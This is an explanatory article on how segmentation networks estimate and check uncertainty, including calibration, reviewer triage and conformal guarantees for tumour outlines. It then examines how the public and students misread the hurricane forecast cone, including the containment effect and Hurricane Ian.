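Test-time augmentation runs the same network on several altered versions of a scan. Brioso and colleagues rotated each scan by up to 5 degrees, shifted it by up to 5 voxels and changed its brightness by up to 10%, then realigned the predictions and averaged them. If a voxel's label flips after a small rotation, the label probably depends on details that could change in a second scan of the same patient. The method therefore mainly captures uncertainty that comes from the image, and it will miss an error that the network repeats on every version.

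### Two voxels with the same average

Suppose ten models examine two voxels. At voxel A, all ten say 0.5. At voxel B, five say 0 and five say 1.

| | Voxel A | Voxel B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation across models | 0 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the mean probability | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the ten models | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Mutual information (the difference) | 0 bits | 1 bit |

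A map of the mean prediction, or of its entropy, looks identical at the two voxels. Mutual information separates them by subtracting the average entropy of the individual models' predictions from the entropy of their mean prediction. At A, each model's prediction is uncertain, which suggests ambiguous tissue, and a better scan or a biopsy may help. At B, the models make certain but conflicting predictions, and half of them are wrong. More training cases of this kind might resolve the disagreement, or an expert might see immediately which half is right.

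A map of the standard deviation alone would be dangerous at A because it would show no doubt there. *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026) addresses this by rescaling the standard deviation and the models' average entropy to run from 0 to 1, then averaging them. If A and B mark the ends of both scales, A scores (0 + 1)/2 and B scores (1 + 0)/2, which is 0.5 for each. The map now marks both voxels as doubtful but no longer shows why. That may be acceptable in a clinic. Guennoun and colleagues think a single combined range is more practical for doctors, and that the split between ambiguity and disagreement may matter more to developers deciding which data to collect.

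### Evidence for and against tumour

Ten answers of 0.5 don't show whether the models have seen many similar voxels that split evenly or hardly any. Evidential deep learning tries to supply that information. For each voxel, the network of Guennoun and colleagues outputs two amounts of evidence, one for tumour and one against. Adding 1 to each gives the two parameters of a Beta distribution, α₁ for tumour and α₀ against, which describes how plausible each possible probability of tumour is. The best single estimate is

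α₁ / (α₀ + α₁),

and the variance around it is

α₀α₁ / [(α₀ + α₁)² (α₀ + α₁ + 1)].

With one unit of evidence on each side, both parameters are 2, the estimate is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.22. With 49 units on each side, the estimate is still 0.5 but the standard deviation falls to 0.05. The network learns to produce these units from a training objective that rewards overlap with the reference outline and penalizes confident mistakes, so they are not a count of real training cases.

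Earlier research found that a single evidential network can give unreliable uncertainty values, so Guennoun and colleagues trained five. They add the average of the five variances, which they call aleatoric-like uncertainty, to the variance of the five estimates, which they call epistemic-like. The name "aleatoric-like" fits poorly because, in the example above, the variance falls twentyfold as evidence builds up, although the tissue remains just as ambiguous. If all five networks had plenty of evidence that a voxel was ambiguous, both components would be low there.

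The outlines they build from the same distributions would still mark such a voxel as doubtful. At each voxel they draw 1,000 probabilities, each from one of the five distributions at random. An inner, high-confidence outline keeps the voxels where at least roughly 97.5% of the draws exceed 0.5, and an outer, inclusive one keeps those where as few as about 2.5% do. The volumes of the two outlines form the 95% range. This calculation moves all the voxels to their low ends or all to their high ends, so the range is wider than it would be if the errors were independent.

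Mixing network designs improved the ranges but somewhat reduced accuracy. The best-calibrated version mixes three designs and had 93% coverage and a median Dice score of 0.93. Five networks of one design had a higher median Dice score, 0.95, but 87% coverage. At Duke, coverage fell to 72.8% for the mixture and 60.6% for the single design. The designs tended to fail on different scans, which made their disagreement more informative. UCSF, which has applied for a patent on the method, describes the volume estimates as well calibrated without mentioning the drop at Duke.

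### Sampling whole outlines

Some models produce many complete outlines for the same scan. The Probabilistic U-Net turns a random code into a plausible outline, and each new code gives another. PHiSeg does this at several levels of detail, and stochastic segmentation networks model how neighbouring pixels vary together. Diffusion models produce each outline by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Developers usually train these models on scans that several experts have outlined, so the spread of samples is meant to resemble the spread of expert opinion.

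*Volumetric Directional Diffusion* (Wu, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) computes each voxel's probability, *p*, as the share of sampled outlines that include it. If 12 of 16 outlines include a voxel, *p* is 0.75 and the uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), is about 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.25.

The samples hold more information than this map. If 15 of the 16 outlines fit inside a surgeon's planned line, the estimated chance that the line encloses the whole tumour is about 94%. A voxel map can't give that figure because it doesn't record which voxels appear together in the samples. But the estimate is only as good as the samples. If experts all trace the same visible edge of a glioblastoma, their outlines give the model no information about the tumour cells beyond it.

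The samples also have to make anatomical sense. Wu and colleagues tested a diffusion model that samples each slice of a lung scan separately. On single slices, the best-matching samples had a Dice score of 0.75 against the experts' outlines. When the slices were stacked into a volume, the score fell to 0.25 because neighbouring slices did not fit together. Their own model, which starts from one ordinary outline and samples only changes to it, reached 0.80 in three dimensions. On one of their three datasets, however, the older Probabilistic U-Net matched the experts' outlines better (0.77 against 0.63). Starting from a fixed outline probably also makes the samples less likely to include a second tumour that the outline missed.

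### Recording the doubt of the person drawing

Most training scans come with one outline and no record of where the annotator hesitated. Baumgartner, Laslo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward uncertainty-aware manual delineation of brain tumours*, tested whether eye and mouse movements could reveal where annotators hesitate without giving them extra work.

Researchers recruited 36 medical professionals at a radiology congress and showed each four scan slices of a diffuse childhood brain tumour. Participants had one minute to describe the tumour's boundary aloud and another to trace it with the mouse, while a camera tracked their eyes. After exclusions, 28 people remained, and seven of those excluded had failed to find the tumour. The researchers measured uncertainty at each point of an outline as that point's average distance from the other participants' outlines.

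A model that combined gaze, mouse and image features explained 39% of the variation in this distance. Uncertainty was greater when eye movements were faster, but most of the information came from the image. In a separate statistical model, behaviour alone explained 2% of the variation, image features alone 24%, and both together 30%. So far, eye-tracking adds little to what software can get from the scan.

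The measure also captures disagreement between people, which differs from one person's doubt because someone can confidently draw a line where colleagues would draw a different one. Participants could not see the trace they were drawing and rated their own segmentation experience at 2.2 out of 5, so some of the differences were probably accidental drawing errors.

Baumgartner and colleagues also computed the segmentation network's uncertainty with test-time augmentation and found no consistent link with the variation between experts. A model's uncertainty map is therefore a poor guide to where experts would differ, at least for this tumour and this network.

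### Checking calibration where it matters

To check calibration, researchers group voxels by the model's confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its voxels that the model got right. The expected calibration error is the average gap across groups, weighted by group size.

This number can look excellent when computed over a whole scan, even if the model is badly wrong at the tumour's edge. If 98% of voxels are obvious background with a gap of zero, and the 2% near the edge have a gap of 20 percentage points, the overall error is only 0.4 points. Brioso and colleagues avoid this by counting only voxels within 15 mm of the predicted or the reference boundary.

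Within that band, their single network had a calibration error of 0.062, or about 6 percentage points. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, halved it to 0.031. The method divides the network's raw scores by a constant, here 3, before converting them to probabilities. A probability of 0.99 becomes 0.82, while 0.5 stays at 0.5, so the outline does not move. Reitani's thesis from the same university, *Calibration and Uncertainty Visualisation in Medical Image Segmentation*, also uses 45 whole-body scans. It fitted the constant to held-out data and reduced the error from 0.061 to 0.027. The three types of model needed constants between 2.2 and 2.8, so all were overconfident before scaling.

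In *Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty*, Zeevi, Lieffrig and colleagues (2025) group voxels by their distance from the true boundary. They compare the average stated uncertainty with the actual error rate in each distance band, giving the most weight to the bands closest to the boundary.

Checking calibration band by band can still miss a local problem, because each band runs all the way round the tumour. If the model assigns a 20% chance of error along the whole edge, and the true rate is 40% beside the sinus and zero along an equally long stretch elsewhere, the band averages match. Zeevi and colleagues' third score catches such cases by blurring the uncertainty map and the error map slightly and comparing them place by place. A simpler safeguard is to report calibration separately for the places where a mistake would do most harm, such as the wall of a vein.

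### Why tracing every edge scores well

A good segmentation model makes most of its errors within a few millimetres of the boundary, and almost any uncertainty map shows high uncertainty there. Suppose a scan has 1,000 wrong voxels, 900 of them along the edge and 100 in a separate lobe of tumour that the model missed entirely. Software that shades a band around the model's outline would flag 90% of the errors without any information about the model's confidence, but none of the missed lobe, which a reviewer checking the outline is also most likely to overlook.

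Reitani measured how much real uncertainty maps depend on voxels near the predicted boundary. For a single network, an entropy map flagged 60% of the wrong voxels within 15 mm of the structure. This fell to 36% when Reitani excluded a 2 mm band along the predicted boundary. The drop was smaller for disagreement within a deep ensemble, from 64% to 50%.

Reitani corrects for this by subtracting the entropy that is normal at a given distance from the boundary, so that only unusual uncertainty stands out. With the band left out, the adjusted map flagged 55% of the single network's errors, but it also flagged 9.9% of the correct voxels, against 3.9% for plain entropy. Its F1 score, which balances errors found against false alarms, was slightly lower (0.317 against 0.332). Much of the gain in errors found could therefore have come from flagging more of the scan.

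Some scores reward uncertainty maps for tracing the edge. One of Zeevi and colleagues' measures compares the average uncertainty near the predicted boundary with the average elsewhere, so a plain band around the outline would get a perfect score of 1. In their test on prostate scans, the better of two maps scored higher on this measure in 92% of cases. But they had deliberately made one map diffuse and designed the other to emphasize the boundary, so the test mostly confirms that the measure gives higher scores to maps with bright edges. A fairer evaluation would include a plain band for comparison and count errors away from the edge separately.

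### How many errors a reviewer would catch

Reviewers can't check every voxel of a whole-body scan, so a more practical test sets a limit on how much they review and counts the errors within that area. Brioso and colleagues flagged the most uncertain 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% of each scan. The figures below are the share of wrongly omitted voxels that fell in the flagged area.

| Share of scan flagged | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
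|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 68.7% | 71.8% | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 71.6% | 88.1% | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| Checkpoint ensemble, temperature scaling and augmentation | 75.8% | 92.2% | 98.4% | 99.5% |

Flagging 1% of the scan instead of 0.5% is clearly worthwhile for the two calibrated methods, but going from 2% to 5% adds almost nothing. All the methods tested had similar accuracy, with Dice scores between 0.836 and 0.843, so these gains come from better uncertainty maps rather than better outlines.

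The improvement from temperature scaling probably comes from rounding. Dividing one network's scores by a constant cannot change which of two voxels is more uncertain, so without rounding it should flag the same voxels. But an overconfident network gives many voxels probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that their computed entropy is zero, and the researchers broke these ties at random. In one scan, the uncorrected deep ensemble had non-zero entropy in fewer than 1% of voxels.

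The budgets also cover large volumes. An average scan in this study covers about 427 litres, including the air around the patient, so a 0.5% budget is about 2 litres and a 5% budget is about 21. The reported overlap between flagged voxels and errors implies that roughly a quarter of the flagged voxels were wrong at 0.5%, and only three or four in a hundred at 5%. The study used 20 test patients from one centre, and no clinician reviewed anything with the maps, so it does not show how much time the maps would save.

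Maganti and Gowda (2026), in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, turn this idea into a general procedure. They treat the uncertainty map and the rule for using it as separate choices. The rule ranks pixels, patches or whole images and sends a fixed share to a reviewer, and they then measure the error left in the rest. They tested the procedure on images of retinal vessels, skin lesions and bowel polyps.

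The usual score for an uncertainty map is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong pixel is more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In four of nine combinations of dataset and network, the map with the better score of the two compared led to fewer errors being caught in a 20% review. The share of errors caught also depended on how the software divided the image. With one polyp network, review guided by a dropout map caught 46% of errors when the reviewer received fixed blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, and 80% when the software chose the most uncertain patches of that size.

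No method was best in every comparison. Test-time augmentation beat dropout in all 24 main comparisons in which both used the same number of passes. Ensembles did better than augmentation on two datasets, worse on one and about the same on the fourth. The network's plain probability, which needs no extra computation, beat augmentation in two of the nine combinations and was usually only slightly worse in the others. A hospital choosing a method therefore has to test it on its own images, with the review process it intends to use.

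One of the retinal datasets has outlines from two observers, who disagreed on 5.3% of pixels. Nearly all of the disagreement (91.7%) lay within two pixels of an edge. On the disputed pixels, every uncertainty method performed close to chance at predicting where the network was wrong. This is a limited failure, because whether the network is wrong at a disputed pixel depends on which observer provides the reference. The uncertainty maps were much better at finding the disputed pixels, with scores of about 0.81. Reviewers can therefore use the maps to see where experts may disagree, but not to decide which expert to follow.

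Disagreement between observers explained only part of the weakness near edges. When Maganti and Gowda removed the disputed pixels, most of the gap between edge pixels and the rest remained. The comparison is based on 20 test images, and the protocol assumes that a reviewer corrects every error sent for review, which real reviewers won't always do.

### Guaranteeing a rate of complete outlines

A surgeon who wants the whole tumour inside the line needs a check that counts how many patients had their whole tumour inside it. Avenda Health's encapsulation confidence score is based on this kind of check. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use such counts to give a guarantee about new cases.

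The guarantee applies to whatever unit the developers calibrate on. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* (Borden, Graham‐Knight and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to CT outlines of the heart and lungs and calibrated it on individual pixels, so its 90% setting refers to 90% of pixels. Most pixels are easy to classify, so the guarantee could still hold when a heart outline is wrong along much of its edge.

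Conformal risk control can work with whole patients. Suppose a hospital wants the expected rate of incomplete outlines to be at most 10%, and has 50 patients with trusted reference outlines whom the model has never seen. The developers start with a high threshold on the probability map and lower it step by step, so that the outline grows. At each step they count the patients who still have some tumour outside. They stop as soon as

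(failures + 1) / (50 + 1) ≤ 0.10.

Four failures give 5/51, or 9.8%, which is low enough, but five give 6/51, or 11.8%, which is too high. So at most 4 of the 50 may fail at the chosen threshold, even though 5 of 50 is exactly 10%.

The extra 1 stands for the next patient, whose result nobody knows yet. For each of the 51 patients, the outline must grow by some amount to enclose the whole tumour. If the new patient is like the others, their amount is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking of all 51. The chosen outline is large enough for 46 of the first 50 patients, so it misses part of the new patient's tumour only if their amount is among the five largest of the 51. The chance of that is 5/51.

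*Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) sets out the conditions for the guarantee. The loss, which is 1 for an incomplete outline and 0 for a complete one, must have an upper limit and must never rise as the region grows. The calibration patients and the new patient must be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, as if they all came at random from one pool. The model's probabilities do not need to be calibrated. If they are poor, the guarantee still holds but the outlines become very large. The number of calibration patients limits how low the target can be. A 10% target needs at least 9 patients and a 1% target at least 99, and with only that many, every calibration patient's outline must be complete.

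The method also treats the reference outlines as correct. If the experts outlined only the visible part of a tumour that extends further, the guarantee covers only that part.

#### Why the guarantee is an average

The 10% failure rate is an average over every set of 50 calibration patients the hospital could have drawn and over every new patient. A hospital that draws 50 easy patients will choose too small an outline. If four failures are allowed, the true failure rate at the chosen threshold will be between about 4% and 17% in nine out of ten draws of 50 patients, and above 10% in about 43% of draws. To be 95% sure that the true rate is at most 10%, the hospital could accept only one failure among the 50.

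The average also covers different kinds of patient. Suppose 80% of meningiomas have clear edges, and their outlines fail 2% of the time, while the other 20% touch the sinus, and their outlines fail 40% of the time. The overall failure rate is 1.6% + 8%, or 9.6%, so the guarantee holds, but a surgeon operating at the sinus still faces a 40% chance that some tumour lies outside the outline.

Calibrating each group separately would fix this, but it requires enough patients in every group. If only 10 of the 50 have tumours at the sinus, a 10% target for that group allows no failures, because even one would give 2/11, or 18%. The outline would have to grow until it enclosed the tumour in even the hardest of the ten cases.

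#### Choosing what counts as a failure

Many studies control the average share of tumour voxels that the outline misses, which is easier to achieve. An average of 10% can mean that the outline misses a tenth of every patient's tumour, or that it misses the whole tumour in one patient in ten. *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes an intermediate approach. It sets a tolerance for the missed share, finds the threshold at which each calibration case just meets it, and chooses a threshold that meets the tolerance in the desired proportion of cases. With a tolerance of 5% and a risk level of 10%, the outline should miss no more than 5% of the tumour in about nine patients in ten.

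No threshold helps if the network gives a tumour almost no probability. The outline would have to cover nearly everything to include the tumour, so it would satisfy the guarantee but be useless for treatment.

Conformal methods can also be used to decide how much of an image to send to a reviewer. Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026), in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, trained a second network to predict where the first one's outline was wrong, and used conformal risk control to decide how many pixels to flag. With a single target for all errors, the method met that target on both skin images and breast ultrasound. However, it missed 31.8% and 36.4% of the errors away from the edge, respectively, because errors along the edge made up most of the total.

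Setting a separate target for each region reduced those figures to 19.3% and 20.9%. The flagged area grew by an average of 1.6 percentage points on the skin images and 4.9 on the ultrasound images. That increase seems modest for that reduction, although in the worst 5% of ultrasound images the reviewer would have to check more than 38% of the picture.

Paul and colleagues then applied the skin thresholds to images from another collection, and the rate of missed errors exceeded both targets. The new images broke the assumption of exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer applied. After the researchers recalibrated on 100 images from the new collection, the average rate of missed errors fell below the targets again. A hospital that adopts a conformal method therefore needs reference outlines for some of its own patients before it can rely on the stated rate.

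## How people read a drawn boundary: hurricane forecast maps

A boundary can meet its stated coverage and still mislead the people who use it. For every Atlantic and eastern Pacific storm, the US National Hurricane Center publishes a widening outline that most people call the cone of uncertainty. The Center resets the cone's width every year based on the errors in its recent forecasts, a regular check that many AI outlines lack. Students and Florida residents have still misread the cone in more than one way.

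### What the cone contains

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) predict where the middle of a storm will be at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. Each predicted position gets a circle large enough to contain two-thirds of the NHC's errors at that lead time over the previous five years. The cone is the area these circles sweep out along the track. *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* lists the 2026 radii for Atlantic storms as 25 nautical miles (about 46 km) at 12 hours, 95 (about 176 km) at three days and 200 (about 370 km) at five days.

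So at any one lead time, the storm's centre should fall outside the circle in about one forecast in three. The National Hurricane Center notes that the chance of the entire five-day path staying inside the cone is a separate question. The path has to be inside at every point, which lowers that chance, but a storm that follows the predicted route a day late still counts as inside, which raises it.

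Every storm in a season gets circles of the same size, however much the models' forecasts for it differ. Henson (2022) points out in *Building a better hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’* that the cone may therefore be too wide when the forecasts agree and too narrow when they don't.

The risk changes gradually across the edge. If forecast errors follow a bell curve that is the same in all directions, the storm's centre is one-third as likely to end up near a given place on the edge of a two-thirds circle as near the predicted position. For the 2026 five-day circle, the centre is only about 11% less likely to end up near a town 10 km outside the edge than near one 10 km inside.

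The cone also covers only the storm's centre. It does not show how far the winds reach, how high the sea will rise or where heavy rain will fall. Suppose damaging winds extend 150 km from the centre. The 24-hour circle has a radius of 72 km, so even if the centre follows the forecast exactly, those winds would reach 78 km beyond the cone on each side.

A separate map for storm surge shows the flood depth that each place has a 10% chance of exceeding. By the threshold rule for a single location, acting on a 10% chance makes sense if being caught unprepared by a flood does at least nine times as much harm as taking an unnecessary precaution. The cone's two-thirds figure is not tied to the harm from either error in this way, and it is not the chance that any particular town will be hit.

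### A wider cone looks like a bigger storm

The cone widens with time because forecasts become less certain, but many people take the widening to mean that the storm will grow.

Ruginski, Boone and colleagues (2016), in *Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations*, compared five displays: a cone with a centre line, a cone without one, a cone whose colour faded as the probability fell, a single track with no uncertainty, and a set of possible tracks. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much damage they expected at an offshore oil platform. When the platform was on the centre line, viewers of the cones expected more damage late in the forecast than early in it, while viewers of the set of tracks expected less. Expecting less makes more sense, because the storm is less likely to hit any particular spot once the possible paths have spread out. Viewers of all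 three cones were also more likely than viewers of the set of tracks to report that the display showed the hurricane growing.

A damage rating combines the storm's size, its strength and the chance of a hit. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, tested judgments of size and strength separately. They showed 179 University of Utah students either cones or sets of tracks for two past hurricanes, with a red dot marking an oil rig, and told them to assume the storm would hit the rig. Some students chose the storm's size on arrival from nine circles, and others chose its wind speed from nine gauges. The maps didn't show whether either changed, so the right answer was always the starting value.

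On the centre line, students who saw the cone raised their estimates of the hurricane's size by 0.69 steps more, and of its wind speed by 0.85 steps more, than students who saw the tracks. Afterwards, 70% of the cone group and 39% of the track group agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger. Removing the outline reduced this misreading but did not end it, perhaps because the tracks also spread out with time.

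Students who saw the tracks also made an error. They lowered their wind-speed estimates by about 0.4 steps for every 100 km between the rig and the centre line, roughly twice the decline seen with the cone. Distance should not have mattered, because the students were supposed to assume a hit. Padilla and colleagues interpret the steeper decline as a sign that viewers noticed how densely the tracks were packed. That may be right, but the density shows how likely a hit is, and the students were asked how strong the storm would be if it hit.

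### The edge looks like the end of the danger

The containment effect is the tendency to treat places inside a drawn line as at risk and places outside it as safe. It can lead someone just outside the cone to underestimate the chance of being hit. Reading the cone's width as the storm's size is a different mistake, and it can lead someone on the centre line at the five-day mark to overestimate the storm.

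Witt, Clegg and colleagues, in *Dynamic Ensembles versus Cones of Uncertainty*, measured the containment effect by asking 40 students at Colorado State University whether to evacuate a town about 12 hours before a hurricane arrived. Some trials showed a cone. Others showed an animation of 18 small squares flying across the screen, each following one possible path, with 12 of the 18 inside the area the cone would have covered. Eleven of the students saw only the animation.

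Towns near the edge were, on average, about half a centimetre inside or outside it on the screen. Averaged over both displays, the evacuation rate was 18 percentage points lower just outside the edge than just inside. This drop was 18 points larger with the cone than with the animation, which implies drops of about 27 and 9 points respectively. Some drop is reasonable because the risk falls with distance, but students gave the cone's edge too much weight even though the instructions had explained that the cone contained 67% of the predicted paths.

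In the middle of the forecast area, students evacuated 72% of towns with the animation, compared with 94% with the cone. The researchers did not quantify the losses from evacuating a town or from failing to evacuate one that was hit, so neither rate can be called correct. Still, an emergency manager would worry about a display that makes people on the most likely path less willing to leave. Witt and colleagues suggest using animation early, to get people across a wider area to prepare, and a cone later, to get the most threatened towns to evacuate.

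Besides having a boundary line, the cone stayed on the screen until the student answered, while the animation ran once, for about 150 milliseconds. After such a short look, students may have remembered only vaguely where most of the paths went, which could itself make the decline in perceived risk more gradual. In a later experiment, *Comparisons of Perceptions of Risk for Visualizations Using Animated Risk Trajectories* (Witt, Labe and Clegg, 2022) again found that perceived risk fell sharply with the cone and gradually with animation. Animation also led many more people far from the most likely path to think they should prepare.

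In *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation of Hurricane Forecast*, Millet, Majumdar and colleagues tested two redesigns of the usual cone, one with a blurred edge and one with darker shading towards the middle. They showed 43 university students forecasts for nine storms in all three designs. Students divided 100 points among eight compass directions according to where they thought the storm's centre would go. Neither redesign brought their answers closer to those of three experienced hurricane forecasters than the usual cone did. The task measured beliefs about the storm's direction, not how safe people feel just outside the edge, which blurring might still change.

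### When a drawn track crosses the town

Sets of tracks avoid the hard edge, but each track is a line that people can take too literally. In a second experiment, Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students two oil rigs about 100 km apart and asked which would suffer more damage. One rig was closer to the middle of the forecast and therefore more at risk. Students chose the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials when a drawn track happened to cross the closer one, and in 304 of 688 when a track crossed the farther one instead. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of choosing the closer rig was 99.7% in the first case and 64% in the second.

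A third experiment let 35 students answer that the damage would be equal, which they did in about a fifth of trials. In the other trials, they picked the farther rig 238 times out of 420 when a track crossed it and once out of 481 when none did. The drawn tracks are only a sample of the possible ones, and another sample from the same forecast might have missed the farther rig.

Drawing more tracks would fix part of this problem. Suppose a town has a 5% chance that the storm will pass over it, and each track is an independent draw from the forecast. With 20 tracks, there is a 36% chance that none crosses the town, and many people there might feel safe because their part of the map is empty. With 64 tracks, the chance is about 4%. With thousands, every town at meaningful risk would have a track through it, but the lines would merge into a solid shape whose outer edge might look like a boundary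 again.

### What Floridians believed about the cone

These experiments mostly tested students who had little reason to know about hurricanes. Only 3% of those in Padilla and colleagues' first experiment had been through one. In 2019, Evans, Broad and colleagues showed a cone graphic to 2,847 people who had lived in Florida for at least 18 months and asked them true-or-false questions about it (*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”*). In response, 48% said that the cone shows all possible paths of the storm's centre, and the same share said that areas outside it are not predicted to be damaged. When asked about the graphic as a whole, 44% thought it gave the storm's forecast size.

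An error rate of 48% on a true-or-false question is about what guessing would produce. The survey therefore shows that many Floridians did not know what the cone contains, but it does not show that half of them firmly believed it held every path. The question about damage is ambiguous because the cone does not predict damage anywhere, so a careful reader could answer "true." Other answers suggest haste or confusion about the response scale. For example, 29% of respondents said they would be "least worried" by a hurricane warning, and more people were "most worried" by the letter for a tropical depression than by the one for a major hurricane.

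The sample was younger and better educated than Florida's population, with 60% under 35. Older people gave more correct answers, so the survey may overstate confusion in the state as a whole. More educated people did not score higher overall, and on some questions they scored lower. The University of Miami (2022) reports that in separate focus groups in Miami, some residents thought they would be safer just outside the cone and others thought there was no risk at all beyond it. These remarks are better evidence of a real containment effect than ticked boxes on a survey, because participants had to put their beliefs into their own words, but they come from only 54 people.

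### Hurricane Ian at the edge

Hurricane Ian came ashore near Fort Myers, in Lee County, Florida, on 28 September 2022. For the four days before that, Henson writes, the landfall area was close to the right-hand edge of each forecast cone. From about four to two days before landfall, the models split into two groups, one forecasting a track north towards the Florida Panhandle and the other a turn east to the middle of the state's Gulf coast. A line down the middle of a cone suggests that the middle is the most likely path, and the cone cannot show two separate groups. Ian also approached almost parallel to the coast, so a small change in its direction moved the landfall a long way.

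A storm surge watch took effect at 11 p.m. on Sunday 25 September, more than two and a half days before landfall, and covered the coast from near Tampa to the Everglades. A surge warning followed at 5 p.m. on Monday. By then, many parts of Fort Myers and neighbouring Cape Coral had a 10–40% chance of a six-foot surge. This exceeded Lee County's criteria for ordering an evacuation, but county officials did not order one until Tuesday.

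It is much less certain that the cone caused the delay. The Miami Herald describes Ian as showing public overconfidence in the cone, which fits the surveys, since people near the edge are the ones a containment effect would mislead. But the officials also had surge probabilities for their own county, and these supported evacuation. They may still have given the cone too much weight, or they may have delayed for another reason, such as wanting to avoid a false alarm. The storm's position on the map doesn't show why they delayed, so finding out would require other evidence, such as interviews or records of their discussions.

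### The cone in 2026

The standard cone still contains two-thirds of past errors at each lead time. As of this year, it also shows tropical storm and hurricane watches and warnings inland as well as along the coast. The National Hurricane Center made this version official after trials in 2024 and 2025, citing social science recommendations and strong support in user feedback. It should help with the containment effect, because a county outside the cone can now be brightly coloured on the same map. But forecasters normally issue watches about 48 hours before dangerous conditions begin, so the colours do little to help someone reading the map four days ahead.

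The Atlantic circles are also 4–8% smaller in 2026 than in 2025 at most lead times. The five-day radius fell from 394 to 370 km, so a town 380 km to the side of the predicted position could have been inside the cone in 2025 and outside it in 2026. The town's risk is a little lower because forecasts have improved, but someone who treats the cone's edge as the limit of the danger would think the town had gone from threatened to safe.

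In May 2026 the Center began issuing a second, experimental cone alongside the standard one. It replaces the circles with ellipses, which allow separately for storms that arrive early or late and storms that stray to one side. According to the National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics* (2026), the storm's centre should stay inside each ellipse 90% of the time. The centre would then fall outside in one forecast in ten instead of one in three, making the containment effect less dangerous even if it remained just as common. But a larger cone may worsen the other misreading, since it looks like a larger storm.

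Whether an ellipse holds 90% of storm centres depends on how the Center sizes it. The published descriptions refer to the 90th percentile of the errors along and across the track, but do not specify how the Center calculates the ellipse from them. If it used the two separate percentiles as the ellipse's half-length and half-width, and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the ellipse would hold only about 74% of storm centres. Both dimensions would need to be about 30% larger to hold 90%. The Center can easily check the ellipses against past storms.

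The Weather Service collected comments on the new cone through an online survey until 30 November 2026. Comments can show which version people prefer, but not which one they read correctly. A better test would be to show each cone to a separate group of coastal residents and ask what they would do if they lived just outside the line.

### AI forecasts and the same map

Forecasters have long used ensembles, in which they run a weather model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions and compare the resulting tracks. Traditional models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. AI models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and they run much faster. Wallace Hogsett, then the National Hurricane Center's science operations officer, said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer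 Wallace Hogsett* that forecasters might soon have thousands of possible outcomes for a storm. He also explained that AI and physics-based models make different kinds of errors, so using both gives forecasters a better idea of the full range of outcomes.

The Center first used AI models in its live forecasts in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, found that the average track of Google DeepMind's ensemble was slightly more accurate than the official Atlantic forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September this year DeepMind's track forecasts were beating the official ones by as much as 30% five days ahead.

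Hurricane Isaias, which struck near Destin in the Florida Panhandle in October 2026, was a clear success for these models. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by HurriLab, a company Hogsett founded after leaving the Center. The main physics-based ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least a day late, while DeepMind's ensemble predicted its timing to within a few hours three days ahead and was closest on its location. HurriLab's score depends on both how far an ensemble's tracks were from the storm's actual position and how far they were from each other, so a tight bundle of tracks in the wrong place does worse than a loose one with the same average error. Checking whether the ensemble is calibrated, however, would take many storms.

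Better tracks reach the public mainly through the official forecast, which blends several models. Forecasters also smooth out sudden changes, because a county cannot start and cancel an evacuation every six hours. DeepMind's track for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September, was more accurate than the official one but at first shifted far more between updates. For Isaias, however, Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the Center's blended forecast predicted intensity better than DeepMind's model did.

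The cone's width responds slowly to these improvements because it depends on five years of official errors. If those errors fell by 30% in a single season, the next year's cone would shrink by only about a fifth of that. Once all five years reflect the improvement, a third of storm centres will still fall outside each circle, because the Center sizes the circles that way. The winds and surge will reach as far from the centre as they do now, so as the cone narrows, more of the places in danger will lie outside it.

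AI ensembles could help more if the cone were allowed to vary from storm to storm. For Ian, such a cone would have been wide while the models disagreed, and shading could have shown the two groups of tracks. Henson cites a 2018 study by Nicholas Leonardo and Brian Colle in which ensemble-based cones, like the official cone, contained the storm at least two-thirds of the time over eight seasons. The Center has considered the idea, but one objection was that the cone's size might change wildly from one forecast to the next. The outer line would still encourage a containment effect.

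### From students to professionals

None of these experiments tested emergency managers or doctors as readers of the map. Millet and colleagues recruited three expert forecasters, but used their answers as the standard for marking the students. The size of the effects in professionals is therefore unknown.

These effects may be smaller among professionals, because they usually know how the boundary was made and have other information, as Lee County's officials did. Reading a wide cone as a large storm is mostly a misunderstanding of the symbol, and a short explanation may correct it in someone who uses the map for work. The containment effect seems harder to remove, because the students in Witt and colleagues' study showed it even though they knew that a third of the paths lay outside the boundary.

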